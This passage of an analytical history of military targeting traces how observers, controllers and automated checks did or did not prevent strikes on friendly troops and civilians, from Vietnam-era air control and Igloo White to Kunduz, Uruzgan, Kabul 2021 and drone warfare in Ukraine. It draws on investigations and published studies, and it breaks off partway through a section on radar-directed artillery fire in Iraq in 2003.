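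Even when a controller could see the aircraft, he had little time to correct a late mistake. On March 13 a controller cleared a jet to drop when it seemed to be on a good heading, then saw it turn towards friendly troops. He had about two seconds before the pilot released four firebombs, and could not stop him.

A controller could also follow the procedure carefully and still endanger friendly troops. On February 28 a controller asked about friendly positions, checked them with the pilots and chose attack headings to keep bombs away from them. But the ground commander had failed to report one unit east of the target. The last bombs killed one soldier and wounded two.

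Commanders could knowingly accept the danger. In October 1971 a controller refused to direct napalm within 60 metres of friendly troops, because the minimum safe distance was 109 metres. An American adviser replied that his unit was pinned down and needed the strike. The controller agreed after the adviser and the South Vietnamese commander accepted responsibility by giving their initials over the radio. One soldier died, but investigators found no negligence by the controller or the pilot.

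The investigators also found pressure to use the bombs. Project CHECO quotes one who blamed releases in poor conditions on the "stigma" of returning to base with unused bombs. He wrote that a policy of "getting rid of the ordnance" had led to some short rounds and wasted many bombs. On July 1, 1972, two jets short of fuel reached a target at night in bad weather. The controller cleared the second jet without seeing it, and its bombs landed about 1,300 metres from the target, near friendly troops. Such pressure can lead both controllers and pilots to treat permission to drop as the default.

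Sometimes an objection stopped an attack. On April 22, 1972, a ground commander cleared a gunship crew with failing navigation equipment to fire on a base that the crew believed was enemy territory, and the crew fired two bursts. A second ground commander heard the radio traffic and warned that the gunship was over friendly territory. The crew stopped and described the target again, and the first commander cleared it a second time. The second commander told the crew not to fire, another controller confirmed that the area was friendly, and the gunship left. The first commander's clearance, which was the fail-safe check, was wrong both times, and the veto came from someone who happened to be listening.

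The studies are much better evidence about harm to friendly troops than about harm to civilians. Only two of the 12 incidents in 1971 are known to have killed civilians, one a boy near Da Nang and the other the people on the Mekong. Soldiers who were bombed usually had a radio and a commander who could complain, although Adamcik found that South Vietnamese commanders often kept quiet, apparently because they valued the air support. Villagers in areas held by the Viet Cong had no such way to complain. The studies also leave out every strike that a controller stopped in time, so they cannot show how often the check worked.

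### The nine-line briefing and the three types of control

Under modern procedure, the controller and pilot must compare what they know before the attack. The US armed forces' joint manual, *Close Air Support*, sets out a nine-line briefing. The first three lines give the starting point for the attack run, the heading and the distance to the target. The next three give the target's elevation, description and location. The seventh describes any mark, such as smoke or a laser. The eighth gives the position of friendly troops, and the ninth gives the direction in which the pilot should leave. The controller then adds any restrictions, such as a required attack heading.

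The pilot reads back at least the elevation, location and restrictions, which should expose an error like the misheard map reference of October 1971. Like the artillery observer's call for fire, the briefing has no line for the position of the nearest civilians, although the controller can mention them in the remarks or restrictions.

Next, the controller and pilot make sure they mean the same place. The controller usually starts with something large, such as a river bend or a road junction, and works towards the target in small steps. The pilot says "contact" on seeing a landmark and "tally" on seeing the target itself. This procedure is meant to catch mistakes like the one the pilot made over the bald hill.

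When the pilot begins the attack, the controller says "cleared hot" to permit the release of a weapon, or "abort" to stop the attack. If the controller says nothing, the pilot is not allowed to release. After "cleared hot", the pilot may go ahead unless someone says "abort", so the fail-safe check becomes a veto check for the last few seconds.

Since 2003 the manual has divided control into three types:

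| Type | What the controller must see | What the permission covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both the attacking aircraft and the target | One attack |
| 2 | Not necessarily the aircraft or the target at the moment of release | One attack |
| 3 | Neither | Several attacks, within set limits |

Under Type 2, a controller who cannot see the target relies on another source, such as a scout or video from an aircraft. Under Type 3, the controller says "cleared to engage", and the crew may then attack repeatedly within the limits without asking each time. After that permission, the only check on each attack is the controller's veto, given by calling "abort".

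The Air Force's March 1971 order that a controller must see the aircraft therefore survives only in Type 1. The reason for it had weakened. An unguided bomb goes roughly where the aircraft is heading, so a controller who watched the dive could spot a dangerous mistake. A satellite-guided bomb flies to the coordinates entered into it, and a crew may release it from too high for anyone on the ground to see the aircraft.

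Later editions of the manual distinguish "bomb on target", in which the pilot must find the target, from "bomb on coordinate", in which the pilot needs only the correct coordinates. A controller using Type 2 control can clear an attack on a coordinate. Neither the controller nor the pilot then has to see the target, although the controller must still give permission. Crews had dropped bombs on coordinates under radar direction decades earlier, but this procedure brought the practice into ordinary close air support.

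Vernon Loeb reported in The Washington Post in March 2002 that an American controller near Kandahar, Afghanistan, had changed the battery in his satellite positioning device while preparing a strike on December 5, 2001. When the device restarted, it displayed its own position instead of the target's. The controller passed on those coordinates, and a satellite-guided bomb killed three American soldiers and several Afghan allies. A readback could not have caught the error, because the pilot would have repeated the same wrong numbers.

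### The convoy near Djakovica

NATO had no ground troops directing its strikes in Kosovo in April 1999. Pilots acted as controllers instead, generally from about 15,000 feet to stay clear of Serbian air defences. On April 14, NATO aircraft bombed vehicles carrying Kosovo Albanian refugees near Djakovica. The committee that reviewed the campaign for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal reported in 2000 that 70 to 75 people were killed.

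Brigadier General Daniel Leaf, who commanded an American fighter wing, described the attack at a NATO briefing five days later. An F-16 pilot acting as an airborne controller saw houses burning and vehicles moving away from them. He concluded that Serbian forces were driving from village to village setting fires, and bombed the leading vehicle. Other aircraft then joined the attack. Because the pilot who dropped the first bomb was also responsible for identifying the target, no separate controller had to agree with him first.

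A human observer had misidentified the convoy, and people had died by the time doubts about it led to another look. The crew of a slower aircraft, who had a better view, examined the vehicles through binoculars and reported that some were civilian, and the attacks stopped. The tribunal's committee thought the aircrews could have benefited from looking from a lower altitude early on, but did not find the recklessness that criminal charges would have required.

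### The fuel tankers at Kunduz

On the night of September 3-4, 2009, Taliban fighters seized two fuel tankers near Kunduz in northern Afghanistan. The tankers got stuck on a sandbank in a river, and people gathered to take the fuel. Colonel Georg Klein, the German commander of the base at Kunduz, feared that the Taliban would use the tankers as bombs. His air controller was with him in a command post several kilometres away, watching infrared video from the aircraft. The video showed people as small dots and could not show whether they were fighters.

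An Afghan informant supplied the identification by telephone. The European Court of Human Rights records in *Hanan v. Germany* (2021) that Klein had someone call the informant at least seven times to check that no civilians were at the scene. Each time, the informant said that everyone there was an insurgent. The repeated calls tested whether his account was consistent, but they did not add a second source.

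Two American F-15E crews had come in response to a report of "troops in contact", meaning soldiers fighting the enemy, but no German or allied troops were fighting at the sandbank. When the crews asked about the threat, the controller said the people there posed an imminent one. The crews offered several times to fly low over the tankers to warn the crowd and give it a chance to scatter. Klein's side refused and asked them to bomb. The crews dropped two 500-pound bombs at about 1:50 in the morning.

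Estimates of the death toll vary widely, and some exceed 100. Germany later made payments for 91 people killed and 11 injured, without accepting legal liability. The crews had waited for permission, questioned it and suggested an alternative, but they depended on the controller for the facts that would have justified refusing. German prosecutors closed their case against Klein in 2010, after concluding that he had believed only insurgents were present when he ordered the strike.

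## Positive identification: what seeing a target can establish

The infrared video at Kunduz showed that people were there, but not who they were. Before attacking, forces must normally have positive identification of the target as a lawful military one. The rules card that US ground troops carried in Iraq in 2003 required "reasonable certainty" of this. Soldiers who lacked that certainty had to ask the next commander up.

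### Detecting, watching and identifying

A camera may detect a pickup truck with four men in the back, and software may correctly label it a truck, but neither step establishes whether the men are fighters or farm workers.

Watching a target shows where it goes and what people do, but someone still has to interpret the picture. On November 12, 2015, staff of the US-led coalition watched a person in Ramadi, Iraq, dragging what they called "an unknown heavy object". The object was a child, who died in the strike. According to Airwars, a group that tracks civilian deaths, reviewers noticed the smaller figure when they replayed the video on a 62-inch high-definition television. In December 2016, the coalition watched a building in Raqqa, Syria, for six hours and wrongly concluded that the people there had weapons and tactical vests. The strike that followed killed at least seven civilians.

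A crew can also start following the wrong person after identifying the right one. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) describes cases in which a surveillance crew tracking a genuine fighter confuses his vehicle with a civilian one without noticing. The longer the crew watches, the more chances it has to make this mistake.

A correct identification does not settle whether an attack is lawful. Just Security's *“Reasonable Certainty” vs “Near Certainty” in Military Targeting* separates the decision that someone is a legitimate target from the decision that the expected harm to civilians is not excessive. A commander may correctly identify a man as a fighter and still have to hold fire because the man is in a crowded market. But even a careful estimate of harm to bystanders doesn't protect people mistaken for the target, because the attackers don't count them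 as civilians.

### Reasonable certainty and the evidence for it

The US standard doesn't specify a percentage. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, argue that treating certainty as a single fixed threshold doesn't match how armed forces choose targets. Governments can also set a stricter level as policy, as the Obama administration did in 2013 when it required near certainty that the target was present before a strike outside a war zone. The first Trump administration reportedly lowered this to reasonable certainty. Both versions concern whether a particular person is at the location, and assume that someone has already correctly established that the person is a legitimate target.

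The easiest evidence to use is a uniform, a tank or someone firing a weapon. Iraqi army units offered plenty of this evidence in 2003 and were usually some distance from civilians. The Taliban wore no uniforms, so American troops in Afghanistan often relied on signs of hostile intent, which US rules define as the threat of imminent use of force. US forces also cited hostile intent as their reason for firing on a van near Barisha, Syria, in 2019.

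The nationality of the troops could affect how much they had to check. Sewall and Lewis (2010), in *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties*, a study for the US military, compared the American rules with those of the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), the NATO-led force in Afghanistan. American troops could treat a wider range of threats as imminent and attack in self-defence. When the same suspicious behaviour posed no immediate danger, other countries' troops had to rule out harm to nearby civilians before attacking.

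Behaviour is weak evidence because innocent people often do things that look suspicious. Insurgents had attacked American soldiers in Kunar province every day for a week when, on May 15, 2011, the soldiers saw four people digging and moving rocks on a ridge near a place insurgents had attacked from before. None of the four wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men, and one seemed to have a weapon slung across the back. The commander approved an attack, which killed one girl and wounded four other people, all aged between 6 and 17. They had been cutting grass for their animals with sickles and carrying it in their headscarves.

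The soldiers were right that nobody was wearing a headscarf and that someone was carrying a metal object. A sharper picture might have shown the sickles, but because of the daily attacks, the soldiers already had an explanation for what they saw.

### How often attackers misidentified civilians

The most widely cited figures come from work by Larry Lewis, an analyst at CNA, a US research organisation that studies military operations. He and his colleagues developed their method by studying friendly fire. They reconstructed each incident from investigation reports, data recorded by combat systems and press accounts, then looked for recurring causes. In 2009 they began applying the method to civilian casualties in Afghanistan.

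Lewis then worked with Sarah Sewall of Harvard on the 2010 study, which they believed was the first comprehensive examination of civilian casualties in an ongoing US war. Their core team of four analysed military data and interviewed troops in Afghanistan during two visits that spring. They found that troops sometimes attributed hostile intent to civilians who were merely acting unexpectedly. They warned that their data ranged from robust to nonexistent.

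Lewis found that attackers had often aimed at the civilians they killed, believing them to be the enemy. Until then, the US military had assumed that civilians mostly died as bystanders in attacks on real targets. Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis' *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), which Lewis wrote for the US Joint Staff, calls misidentification the primary cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan. CNA (2018) attributes about half of all US-caused civilian casualties there to misidentification, and Lewis and Ilachinski attribute about half of the incidents to it. "About half" is a rough figure, because one air strike may kill dozens of people and the share of casualties can therefore differ from the share of incidents.

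Writers sometimes apply the figure of one half too broadly. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) cites it alongside a total of more than 2,000 incidents, but that total covers CNA's work on several wars, while the half refers to Afghanistan.

No figure for Iraq is as prominent. The best early data concern checkpoints and convoys, where soldiers fired on drivers who seemed threatening. US forces killed or wounded more than 500 civilians this way in the first half of 2005. Many of these soldiers were much closer to the people they shot than a pilot or drone operator would be, but they could not tell why a car had failed to stop. Lewis and Ilachinski found that drivers at checkpoints often missed hand signals in the dust, and that some thought a green warning laser meant they could go.

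The journalist Azmat Khan and a colleague visited three areas of northern Iraq and examined 103 air strikes from the later air war against Islamic State. They found that 20 of the strikes had caused civilian casualties, and that in about half of those there was no discernible target nearby, according to PBS NewsHour's *Report finds disparities in civilian deaths from U.S.-led ISIS bombing campaign*. A visit after a strike might miss a fighter who had been there only briefly, but it can also uncover deaths the military never recorded.

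Khan later obtained more than 1,300 of the US military's own assessments, which she described in *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (2021). She told Democracy Now! (2021) that misidentification was common in them, mainly because of confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence as support for what one already believes. In one case an official from the US aid agency read the footage differently from the military analysts. A man Khan interviewed thought it had helped that the official had seen less of that kind of military analysis and understood conditions on the ground.

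Confirmation bias also affects the identification of friendly troops. In March 2003 two American pilots near Basra noticed orange on some vehicles and wondered whether it was a panel marking them as friendly. Their controller wrongly told them no friendly forces were nearby, so they decided the orange objects were rockets and attacked. The orange was a friendly marking on British vehicles, and the attack killed one soldier.

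Better video does not necessarily prevent mistakes. Common Dreams (2013) reported that Lewis compared strikes in Afghanistan between mid-2010 and mid-2011 and found that drone strikes were about ten times as likely per engagement to cause civilian casualties as strikes by crewed aircraft. This is evidence against the idea that a drone's ability to watch for hours makes its strikes safer, but it doesn't prove that watching by drone causes more mistakes, because the two kinds of aircraft may have flown different missions.

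All these studies examine strikes that took place, and most examine strikes that harmed civilians, so they cannot show how often a soldier's reasonable certainty was correct or how often a second look prevented an attack. Sewall and Lewis noted that ISAF's reporting rules generally covered only bad news. Lewis and Ilachinski describe a helicopter crew who saw two people digging in a road and suspected they were planting a bomb. The crew moved to a different angle, saw that the two were children and held fire.

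ISAF encouraged this kind of patience after 2009. It also asked units to learn before an operation what normal civilian activity looked like, so soldiers had fewer judgements to make under pressure. Lewis and Ilachinski report that civilian harm fell by 20% within the first year. CNA concludes that requiring a person to make the final decision to fire will not be enough to protect civilians, because people in that position made many of the mistakes it studied.

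### Uruzgan, February 2010

Before dawn on February 21, 2010, helicopters landed a US Special Forces team and Afghan forces in Uruzgan province to search the village of Khod. Intercepted messages described insurgents massing to attack them. A Predator drone crew at an Air Force base in Nevada saw two SUVs driving towards the team and assumed they carried the attackers. A pickup truck later joined the SUVs.

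The crew watched the vehicles for about three and a half hours. The drivers changed direction several times and stopped to let their passengers pray. By the end, the vehicles were about 12 kilometres from the American team and had been moving away from it.

Imagery analysts watching the same video at another base raised the doubts. They reported children, and their descriptions were generally less threatening than the ones the crew passed on. But they had no direct link to the troops in Afghanistan, so their reports had to go through the crew.

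The crew resisted the analysts' reports of children. In a transcript that the Los Angeles Times published in 2011, the camera operator doubts that children would be out at that hour, and the pilot complains that the analysts are quicker to report children than rifles. The crew later told the ground team's air controller about an "adolescent", and he answered that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. CNA concludes that the ground force did not know the analysts had reported children. The ground team had therefore heard about a young person, but the description no longer suggested that the group might be civilian.

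The ground commander ordered the attack. Helicopter crews fired missiles at the vehicles, then rockets at people on the ground. The pilots stopped when they saw survivors running in brightly coloured clothes of the kind Afghan women wear. Sewall and Lewis count 23 killed and 12 wounded. Everyone in the vehicles was a civilian, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)*. They included students returning to university, shopkeepers going to buy stock and families visiting relatives.

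Major General Timothy McHale, who investigated for the US military, wrote that the Predator crew had "ignored or downplayed" signs that this was not an attacking force. The Spokesman-Review's *Probe rips drone crew in deaths* quotes him calling their reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional". The Las Vegas Review-Journal reported that he also blamed command posts for failing to give the ground commander the evidence they had.

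The commander's approval was a fail-safe check, but the analysts' doubts could act only as a veto, and the people who had to pass those doubts on did not believe them. Nobody had to confirm that there were no children in the vehicles. The helicopter pilots, who had a closer view, stopped the attack on their own judgement, but only after the first missiles had hit.

### Kabul, August 2021

On August 29, 2021, three days after a bombing at Kabul airport killed 13 American service members, a US drone crew fired a missile at a white Toyota in a family's courtyard. The strike killed 10 civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation.

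American forces followed an aid worker's car for about eight hours, expecting another bombing and looking for a white Toyota. According to US Central Command's investigation, analysts concluded that a package in the car contained explosives because of its size and how carefully people handled it. They thought the driver's erratic route was an attempt to avoid surveillance. The analysts were looking for a bomber and took this behavior as a sign of one, though an aid worker running errands might do the same things.

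That September, CNN reported that the CIA had warned of civilians in the area, possibly including children in the car. CNN's sources said the warning came seconds before the missile struck, too late to prevent the deaths. The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, later found that a child was visible in the video two minutes before the launch. He said the strike team had missed the child, who was easy to miss in real time. The people responsible for the Kabul strike approved it believing that no children were there, whereas those in Uruzgan had heard about children and discounted the report.

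The inspector general, Said, found no violation of the law. He blamed confirmation bias and poor communication (Mahshie, 2021, *Air & Space Forces Magazine*), and also thought a lack of high-resolution video had contributed (Marguiles, 2025, *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*).

Analysts changed their view without a clearer picture, though one might have helped. Within minutes of the strike they reported that it might have killed civilians, and within three hours they assessed that it had killed at least three children. The Pentagon publicly defended the strike until September 17.

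Said recommended that someone sit with the strike team and actively challenge its conclusions. This would add another veto check, held by a person whose job was to object and who wouldn't need a sceptical drone crew to pass on the objection. Automation might also add a check. Lewis and Ilachinski propose software that alerts operators when someone enters the target area, because people concentrating on a target tend to miss new arrivals.

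### Drones as artillery observers

Small drones can give artillery crews a view that few observers had in the past. In Ukraine both armies use them to find targets and correct artillery fire, including behind hills and buildings that block the view from the ground. An operator several kilometres away can watch each shell land and see whether people come out of a house. The drone adds an observer in cases where crews would otherwise have fired at a map position.

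Software is also taking over some of the observer's work. In July 2025 the Pennsylvania National Guard demonstrated Project Shrike, which Carnegie Mellon University developed with US Army backing. *AI, drones help Soldiers speed up artillery missions* (Mueller, 2025) describes how Shrike analyses live video from a commercial drone, picks out possible targets, calculates their positions and recommends how to fire on them. A soldier then accepts or rejects the recommendation. The process takes seconds instead of minutes.

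Shrike keeps the fail-safe check, because nothing happens until the soldier accepts. But an observer who must describe a target in words has to think about what it is, whereas a soldier using Shrike starts with the software's answer. This creates a risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The demonstration was about speed, and Mueller gives no figures on how often the software or its users misidentified a target.

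Many drones in Ukraine now attack targets as well as watch them. Watling and Reynolds, of the Royal United Services Institute, estimated in February 2025 that small drones accounted for 60 to 70% of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. The person who identifies a target with an attack drone is often the one who strikes it. As with the F-16 pilot at Djakovica, a separate controller doesn't necessarily have to agree first.

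Some makers leave the choice of target to the operator and automate the final approach. In 2025 Auterion announced it would supply 33,000 guidance kits to Ukraine. The operator selects a target on the video, and the drone can then track and hit it even if jamming cuts the radio link. The attack still requires a person to choose the target, but an operator who has lost the link cannot call off the drone if a child walks up to the target.

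Ukraine's military intelligence agency reported in June 2025 that Russia was using a drone called the V2U, whose onboard computer could search for and select targets. A program like this may detect a truck by its shape, but it needs other evidence to tell whether the truck is carrying shells or villagers. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reports that a Ukrainian drone developer thought semi-autonomous warfare already posed the danger that the strike in Minab exposed.

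### Drone attacks on civilians in Kherson

In Kherson, drone operators attacked civilians they could see clearly. The UN's Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine reported in May 2025 that Russian drone operators had killed almost 150 civilians and injured hundreds in and around the city since July 2024. They attacked people on foot, on bicycles and in cars, and hit ambulances.

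The commission interviewed residents and examined hundreds of videos, many of which had appeared on Russian Telegram channels. The drones' cameras let operators follow individual people and zoom in on them. The commission concluded that the attacks were deliberate and amounted to murder as a crime against humanity. In October 2025 it reported similar attacks along more than 300 kilometres of the front, across three provinces, and put the toll at more than 200 killed and 2,000 injured. Russia denies that it targets civilians.

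These operators had a better view than the Predator crew over Uruzgan, and often kept the camera on a person until the drone hit. A clear view protects civilians only if the person watching is willing to stop the attack after seeing that the target is a civilian, or if someone else can make them stop.

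## Bombing and shelling without an observer before AI

Unlike the drone operators in Kherson, who watched the people they attacked, gunners and bomber crews long before AI attacked places they could not see, relying on maps, radar and sometimes a computer's prediction. In 1966, the US Army fired nearly 85% of its artillery ammunition in Vietnam at targets nobody was watching. This matters to the first premise, that strikes used to need the word of someone who could see the target, because software cannot have removed the observer from strikes that never had one.

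### Harassment and interdiction fire

One night in October 1966, Major General Arthur Collins, who had recently taken command of the US Army's 4th Infantry Division, heard artillery firing close by at a base camp in South Vietnam. He ran out with his pistol drawn and asked his men where the enemy was. They told him that nobody had attacked, and that it was routine to fire at random times at places where the enemy might be. The guns had fired nearly 700 shells that way that night.

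This was harassment and interdiction fire, which armies use to hinder the enemy's movements and lower morale, without expecting to kill many people. Collins told his men that the shells were unlikely to hit the enemy and more likely to damage property and anger civilians. Each shell also had to be shipped halfway around the world, and soldiers risked ambush hauling it to the camp. Collins cut back this fire in his division, but Hawkins, who recounts the episode in his study of artillery records, found that such efforts were rare until later in the war.

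In *Field Artillery Fire Support for Counterinsurgency Operations*, Hoffer (1987) traces the Army's reliance on heavy shelling to earlier wars in the Pacific and Korea, where commanders learned to spend ammunition to save their soldiers' lives. During the first 24 hours of a battle for Pork Chop Hill in Korea, nine battalions under one fire direction centre fired 37,655 shells, or about one every 2.3 seconds. An observer can tell whether fire this heavy is landing in the right area, but cannot judge each shell. Before the Army went to Vietnam, its instructors were recommending unobserved fire for guerrilla wars as well as conventional ones.

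Hawkins describes most of the unobserved fire in 1966 as harassment and interdiction. That doesn't quite fit his figure of nearly 40% of all ammunition used for such fire before 1968, which is slightly less than half of the 85% fired unobserved. Even without harassment and interdiction, the Army would still have fired a great deal of ammunition unobserved.

Harassment and interdiction fire's share of the Army's ammunition fell to just over 29% in July 1968 and nearly 10% by January 1969, and the Army almost ended the practice in 1970. The historian Lewis Sorley credits General Creighton Abrams, who took over the US command in mid-1968, with cutting unobserved fire to protect civilians. Hawkins argues that the Army made the cuts to save money. They began under Abrams's predecessor, and renewed budget pressure drove each later cut. South Korean forces gave up the practice in late 1968 under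 the same pressure, while the US Marines and the Australians kept firing at high rates until late 1970. The American command presented the change as a way to reduce South Vietnamese resentment only after the Army had nearly completed it.

### Free-fire zones and radar-directed bombing

South Vietnamese officials designated free-fire zones in areas they believed held only enemy forces, where pilots and gunners could attack without getting clearance for each target. The US command later preferred the term "specified strike zone". Aircraft dropped leaflets telling villagers to leave, but some stayed and others returned to their fields, and they were still civilians. The officials' approval was a fail-safe check that attacks were authorized, but it covered a whole area, could be months old, and did not require anyone to confirm before an attack that the villagers had left.

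Commanders sometimes had practical reasons for wanting fewer restrictions. Nalty (2005), in *The War against Trucks*, a US Air Force history, writes that the American embassy in Laos designated some stretches of road as free-fire zones so that fewer aircraft would return to base with unused bombs. Investigators had blamed some mistaken strikes in South Vietnam on the same wish to use up bombs.

B-52 bombers often attacked from above cloud, and from so high that a bomb could take almost a minute to fall. For many of these strikes, a radar crew on the ground directed the bombing under a system called Combat Skyspot. The operators tracked the aircraft, calculated where its bombs would land, told the crew what heading to fly and counted down to the release. The bomber crew waited for the operators' signal, as a pilot waits for a forward air controller's, but the operators were tracking the bomber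 by radar and could not see what was under it.

The American ambassador had to approve areas in southern Laos before B-52s could attack them. The embassy kept records of friendly villages and prisoner-of-war camps, and checked the current positions of roadwatch teams, CIA patrols that watched enemy roads. During the 1969 rainy season the embassy refused three requests because teams were in or near the areas. It then agreed to approve previously investigated areas faster, checking only that no friendly patrols were there.

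The roadwatch teams were human observers whose presence stopped air strikes, but mainly because the bombs might have hit them. General David Jones, vice commander of the Seventh Air Force, found this frustrating. He also complained that the teams' reports were slow and often left out which way the trucks were going. He preferred electronic sensors, partly because he could bomb the area around a sensor.

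In August 1973 a B-52 crew bombed Neak Luong, a Cambodian town on the Mekong held by the US-backed government. The crew was using a radar beacon in the town as a reference point. The navigator was supposed to set the bombing system to aim at a target a known distance and direction from the beacon, but did not switch on this offset, so the system aimed at the beacon. The bombs killed 137 people and wounded 268, by the official count, and the Air Force fined the navigator $700.

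The Air Force knew that Neak Luong was friendly, so better intelligence about the town would not have prevented the mistake. An observer with a radio and a view of the town might have limited the damage. Early in 1971 the US Strategic Air Command had proposed a method for Laos that included such an observer. A gunship, a heavily armed transport aircraft, would find a target and drop a beacon near it. A B-52 would then release one bomb at a time until the gunship's crew confirmed the aim, and then drop the rest. In tests, confirming the aim usually took three bombs.

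This resembled an artillery observer's adjustment of fire. One bomb could still have hit a town by mistake, but the gunship's crew could have stopped the others. Senior commanders opposed the plan for other reasons. One objected that it would turn the gunship into a "ten million dollar" forward air controller and warned that falling bombs could endanger the gunship's fighter escorts. The Air Force did not go ahead with the plan.

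### Igloo White

Under Igloo White, US forces used machines to find targets as well as to aim at them. The idea came from Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor, who in January 1966 proposed a barrier against North Vietnamese infiltration. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, had lost confidence in bombing North Vietnam and took up the plan. A group of scientists worked out many of the details that summer. The program's main target became the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of roads and paths that carried troops and supplies through Laos to South Vietnam. According to Correll's *Igloo White*, the military dropped 20,000 sensors along the trail from aircraft.

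By the dry season of 1969-70, a method called Commando Bolt used the sensors to direct strikes on moving trucks:

1. Aircraft dropped strings of sensors beside a busy road. Acoustic sensors hung from the trees by their parachutes and picked up sounds. Seismic sensors buried themselves in the soil and picked up vibrations.
2. The sensors sent radio signals to an aircraft circling overhead, which relayed them to a surveillance centre at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand.
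3. Computers at the centre stored and displayed the signals. An intelligence officer used the order and timing to estimate the size, direction and speed of a convoy.
4. The officer used a computer to predict when the trucks would pass one of several points chosen in advance.
5. A controller radioed the time and place to an aircraft. A small computer on board gave the crew the course, height and speed they needed to hit that point as the trucks arrived.

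The sensors in a string were about 660 feet apart, or an eighth of a mile. If trucks set off successive sensors 30 seconds apart, they were travelling at 15 miles per hour and would reach a point a mile and a half further on in six minutes. If the drivers stopped, or turned onto a track the analysts did not know about, the bombs would fall on an empty road or on whoever else was there.

Air Force F-4 crews flying these missions bombed by coordinates alone, while Navy and Marine A-6 crews could also find the moving trucks on radar. In other teams, a forward air controller flew to the predicted point, an observer on board looked for the trucks through a night scope, and the pilot marked them with rockets for two attack aircraft. Nalty reports that the Air Force credited the teams that had an observer with 164 trucks destroyed in 378 sorties, and the teams without one with 888 trucks destroyed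 or damaged in 1,848 attacks. Both groups averaged a little under half a truck per flight. This is weak evidence that the observer made no difference, because only the second figure includes damaged trucks and the crews could verify few of their claims. General Alton Slay of the Air Force later doubted that anyone could prove Commando Bolt had destroyed even one truck.

The scientists had warned in 1966 that the enemy would learn to trick the sensors. A North Vietnamese general later explained that his side could recognize aircraft dropping sensors, because they dived at a shallower angle than bombers and the sensors fell more slowly than bombs. Soldiers could then look for the sensors and destroy them, avoid them or play recordings of trucks near them. They also built dummy truck parks and put cans of fuel in wrecked trucks so that a hit would start a convincing fire. *Kill Chain* adds that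 they herded animals past the seismic sensors and hung buckets of urine in trees to set off chemical detectors.

Some errors occurred without any action by the enemy. An acoustic sensor picked up sounds from every direction, as far as a kilometre away. Voices on a recording could be radio interference from an airfield in Thailand or from the Saigon police. Detectors designed to pick up truck ignitions also responded to lightning.

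The Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged 46,000 trucks in four dry seasons. It counted more than 19,000 in 1970-71 alone, before stricter criteria removed 1,500 of them. But North Vietnam had acquired fewer than 6,000 trucks a year from 1968 through 1970. Air Force personnel joked that a "Great Laotian Truck Eater" must be consuming the missing wreckage. According to *Kill Chain*, the CIA found that one year's claims exceeded its estimate of all the trucks in North Vietnam.

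During the 1969-70 dry season, the Air Force tried to verify reported hits by photographing the stretches of road early in the morning afterward. In the first six weeks, the photographs confirmed 7 of 103 reported kills. Crews may have given the wrong coordinates in some cases, and bad weather sometimes delayed the flights long enough for the North Vietnamese to drag wrecks into the jungle. These explanations are plausible, but they are not evidence that the other 96 kills happened. The Air Force left its total unchanged.

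Its estimate of enemy deaths was even weaker. Analysts assumed a crew size for each truck and gun, estimated how many of the crew each type of bomb would kill, and multiplied by the number of bombs dropped. They then added 5% of the troops believed to be travelling the trail. For one dry season, this gave a total of 20,723 people killed, a calculation that Nalty likens to "metaphysics rather than mathematics". The count covered North Vietnamese troops and the Laotians working for them. Farmers also lived in the region, and the method could not show how many of them the bombs killed.

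Even so, Igloo White never replaced human observation. Pilots and forward air controllers still supplied more information about the trail than any other source. After the first dry-season campaign, the Seventh Air Force surveyed 159 people involved in the bombing, including gunship crews, controllers and headquarters staff. Visual reconnaissance had most influenced planning for 56% of them, and the electronic sensors for 27%.

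### Counter-battery radar and fire-control computers

A counter-battery radar finds an enemy gun by tracking a shell it has fired. The radar detects the shell on its way up, measures its position several times and traces its path back to the gun. This calculation is possible because gravity changes the shell's upward speed by a known amount each second.

Suppose a radar detects a shell at heights of 380, 555 and 720 metres, one second apart, and the shell moves 200 metres across the ground each second. It climbs 175 metres in the first interval and 165 in the second, so it climbs 10 metres less each second. It must therefore have climbed 185 metres in the second before the first detection and 195 metres in the second before that. These add up to 380 metres, so the shell left the ground two seconds before the first detection, from a point 400 metres back along its path over the ground.

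This example rounds the effect of gravity and ignores air resistance, which a real radar's computer has to include. The computer also has to allow for the height of the ground, because a gun on a hill is closer to the shell than one in the valley behind it. It can produce a result in seconds, while the enemy crew is still beside the gun.

A shell's path on radar is good evidence of where it was fired from, and often better evidence than a pilot has for deciding that distant vehicles are hostile. But the crew may have moved the gun before the return fire lands, and the radar cannot show who lives nearby.

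Computers also took over part of the safety check. The US Army introduced TACFIRE, a computer system for directing artillery, around the end of the 1970s, and began replacing it with AFATDS, the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System, in the 1990s. These systems help choose weapons and pass on orders, and they also store the boundaries of no-fire areas and other restrictions. When a request for fire arrives, the computer compares the target's coordinates with these boundaries and alerts the operators to any conflict, so they can stop the mission or seek clearance.

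If a protected building is stored as a single point, the computer only has to calculate the distance between that point and the target. A target 300 metres east and 400 metres north of a hospital is √(300² + 400²) = 500 metres away. If the minimum distance is 600 metres, the computer flags the mission. It can check thousands of sites this way without missing one, which a tired soldier with a paper map cannot do. Neither method works for a hospital that nobody has marked.

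### Radar-directed fire in Iraq

Human Rights Watch's *Coalition Conduct in the Ground War*, a chapter of its report *Off Target* (2003), describes the checks that the US Army's Third Infantry Division placed on its artillery during the invasion of Iraq that year. Staff programmed the batteries with a list of 12,700 protected sites, including schools, mosques and hospitals. Crews could not fire on a listed site unless someone manually overrode the block. Officers in one brigade tried to keep strikes at least 500 metres from these sites, but sometimes reduced the distance to 300.

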